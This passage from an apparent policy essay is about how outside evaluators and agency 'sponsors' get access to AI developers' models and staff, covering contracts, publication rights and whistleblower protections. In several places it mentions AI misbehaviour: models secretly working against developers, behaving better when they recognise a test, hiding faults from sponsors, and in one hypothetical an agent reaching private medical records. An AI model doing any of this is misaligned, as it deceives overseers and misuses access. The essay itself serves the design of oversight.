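In their September 2026 letter about evaluators' conflicts of interest, the researchers also asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as company safety staff, and to let evaluators keep full editorial control. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

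ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo will see selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, to judge whether OpenAI would notice a model secretly working against its developers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training, but it will also publish its findings.

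Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is much narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has said that its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list.

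OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when assessors already know whom to ask, but it helps less when an employee wants to raise a problem the assessors haven't thought of. Still, the people on a written list at least know they are allowed to talk.

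Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access. But according to NPR, Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies under a separate business relationship. Financial ties like these would count against a candidate for sponsor.

### How a sponsor's position differs

An evaluator often spends a few days assessing a model, while a sponsor answers for an agent's conduct for as long as it works in the institution. The sponsor needs new information for each proposal, so the developer has far more chances to reward or punish the sponsor. The sponsor may also be the only person asking questions about the agent, whereas several evaluators may be testing the same model.

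Sponsors have some advantages over evaluators. They can return a proposal that the developer hasn't explained, so a developer that withholds information can lose an approval. An evaluator who gets too little access can usually only say so or withdraw. Sponsors also work for the developer's customer, and the agency can keep its own record of everything the agents receive and do on its systems. They need the developer mainly for information from elsewhere, such as changes to the model, internal test results and faults at other customers.

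A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to its internal workings. The problem is smaller for a sponsor, who sees the agent's real work, but an agent that knows its sponsor reads its proposals might still hide a fault from the sponsor.

Publication matters less for most sponsors than for evaluators, because a sponsor's main reader is the rule committee, whose members can sign a confidentiality agreement. But if the committee ignores a serious danger to the public, a sponsor who is allowed to speak only to the committee can do little more than suspend the agent or resign.

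### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from sponsors. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them before the developer fixes them. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Logs can contain other customers' private data, and a careless remark about a fault could become evidence in a lawsuit. METR itself left some search terms out of its report because they named third parties that no one had publicly linked to the incident.

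Developers can also limit access for safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved, and giving outsiders a copy to run would have weakened that precaution. Computing demands can also limit outside testing. OpenAI says it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results for one model, rather than repeat the tests, because the work took so much computing.

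None of these reasons justifies hiding a fault because it is embarrassing. But a developer can describe an embarrassing fault as a security risk, and a sponsor who hasn't seen the details can't prove otherwise, so someone other than the developer has to be able to check whether the risk is real.

### Guaranteed access

The agency can write a sponsor's access into its contract with the developer:

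- The agency stores every agent's inputs, outputs and actions on its own servers.
- The developer answers written questions within five working days, and a proposal stays off the committee's agenda until it has done so.
- The developer reports every change to the model behind an agent, and every serious fault it learns of elsewhere.
- Only the rule committee can withdraw a sponsor's access, and it must give written reasons.
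- Sponsors tell the committee about every request that the developer refused or answered late.

If each of the 12 sponsors asks 100 questions a year and each answer takes an engineer two hours, the developer spends 2,400 hours a year answering them. At $100 an hour, that costs $240,000, a third of what the agency pays its sponsors, and the developer will probably add it to the price. The agency has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because it has little bargaining power once it relies on the agents.

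A developer can meet a contractual deadline for answering a sponsor's questions without giving helpful answers. It might send 3,000 pages of logs, or have a lawyer draft every reply. In the interview with Jefferson Public Radio, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that when assessments are legally required, organisations tend to do the minimum and assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Similarly, a developer bound by contract could stop taking a sponsor's informal calls and refer questions to its compliance department. The committee should therefore allow sponsors to return a proposal when an answer is unclear as well as when it is late.

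Legislation could help institutions that are too small to negotiate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

California's expert group has recommended mandatory independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The group also recommends giving licensed verifiers sufficient access to models, as reported in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the group asks the state to consider assigning auditors itself. The state legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

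An independent body could also decide who gets access. The 2024 open letter asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). For sponsors, this body could hear appeals when a developer claims that someone has misused confidential information. The developer could suspend access to the disputed material immediately, but would have to restore access if it lost the appeal.

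### Publication rights

A sponsor should be able to give the committee their full opinion without the developer's approval, though the developer can still read the draft, correct mistakes and point out secrets. An opinion column in Financial Express proposes a sensible way to settle disputes in AI evaluations. The evaluator would control the technical conclusions, and an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold from the public. The published version would still contain the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

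Suppose one of the agency's sponsors finds that an agent used a database of people's medical records. The developer says that describing the fault would show hackers how to reach the records. The reviewer could remove the technical steps from the public version but keep the finding that the agent had access to private medical data. The committee would read the full version. California's expert group similarly recommends that verifiers give regulators unredacted findings.

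If the agency has 24 such disputes a year and a security expert spends ten hours on each at $150 an hour, the reviews cost $36,000 a year. The committee should not vote on the affected proposals until the reviews are finished. The arrangement fails if the developer picks the reviewer, for the same reasons as when it picks the sponsor.

METR's worry about discouraging future invitations is the best argument against strong publication rights. If access is voluntary, an evaluator who insists on publishing everything may never be given access again, and the public could learn less than it would from a carefully edited report. This argument is much weaker when a contract or law guarantees access. An agency should therefore secure its sponsors' access before or along with their right to publish.

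### Protecting staff who talk to sponsors

Answering a sponsor's questions can be risky for a developer's employees, even when it is part of their job. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, offers them limited help. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an early version of the bill as protecting employees and contractors who reported risks or violations, but its analysis of the narrowed bill mentions only employees. According to CalMatters, the November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

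Whistleblower laws may also fail to cover ordinary conversations. An engineer who explains why an agent ignored half of a dataset might not think of this as reporting a danger, and might not be legally protected. The agency's contract could cover these conversations by listing the subjects the developer's staff may discuss with sponsors and naming, for each agent, several people who can talk without asking permission each time. Written rules would also help the developer, because an employee who leaked something outside the list could not easily claim to have been doing their job.

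Other employees need a safe way to volunteer information. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that, in a 2024 open letter, staff at leading AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The expert organisation could pass relevant warnings to sponsors. In a small team, though, the developer may be able to guess from a warning's contents who sent it.

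The contract could also cover dismissals like those at OpenAI. If the developer dismissed an employee within a year of their speaking to a sponsor, it would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality. The reviewer would tell the agency whether the evidence supported the stated reason, without revealing private details. The review would require the employee's consent and would not get them their job back, but it would give the remaining staff better information than two conflicting public statements.

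### Several sponsors with equal access

A developer can punish one sponsor more easily than it can punish 12. The agency could put all its sponsors' questions and the developer's answers in a shared file, so that each sponsor sees what the others have learned. If the developer answered one sponsor in two days and a more critical colleague in ten, the committee could see the difference and ask for an explanation. A shared file costs little, while giving each agent a second full-time sponsor would double what the agency spends on sponsors' pay to $1.44 million a year.

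Even if sponsors have equal access, the developer can send them all the same poor summary, and the committee would then have no better-informed sponsor to compare the others with. The September letter's request that sponsors get the same access as the developer's own safety staff is therefore more useful than a rule that treats all outsiders alike. Sponsors would rarely need to see as much as those staff do, but the developer should have to explain any difference that affects the sponsors' agents.

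Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 people and 21% with 24. The agency can limit the risk by sharing the most sensitive records with only two or three sponsors, as long as the committee, not the developer, chooses them. One named sponsor should remain accountable for each agent, so that sponsors who share access don't all leave the reading to someone else.
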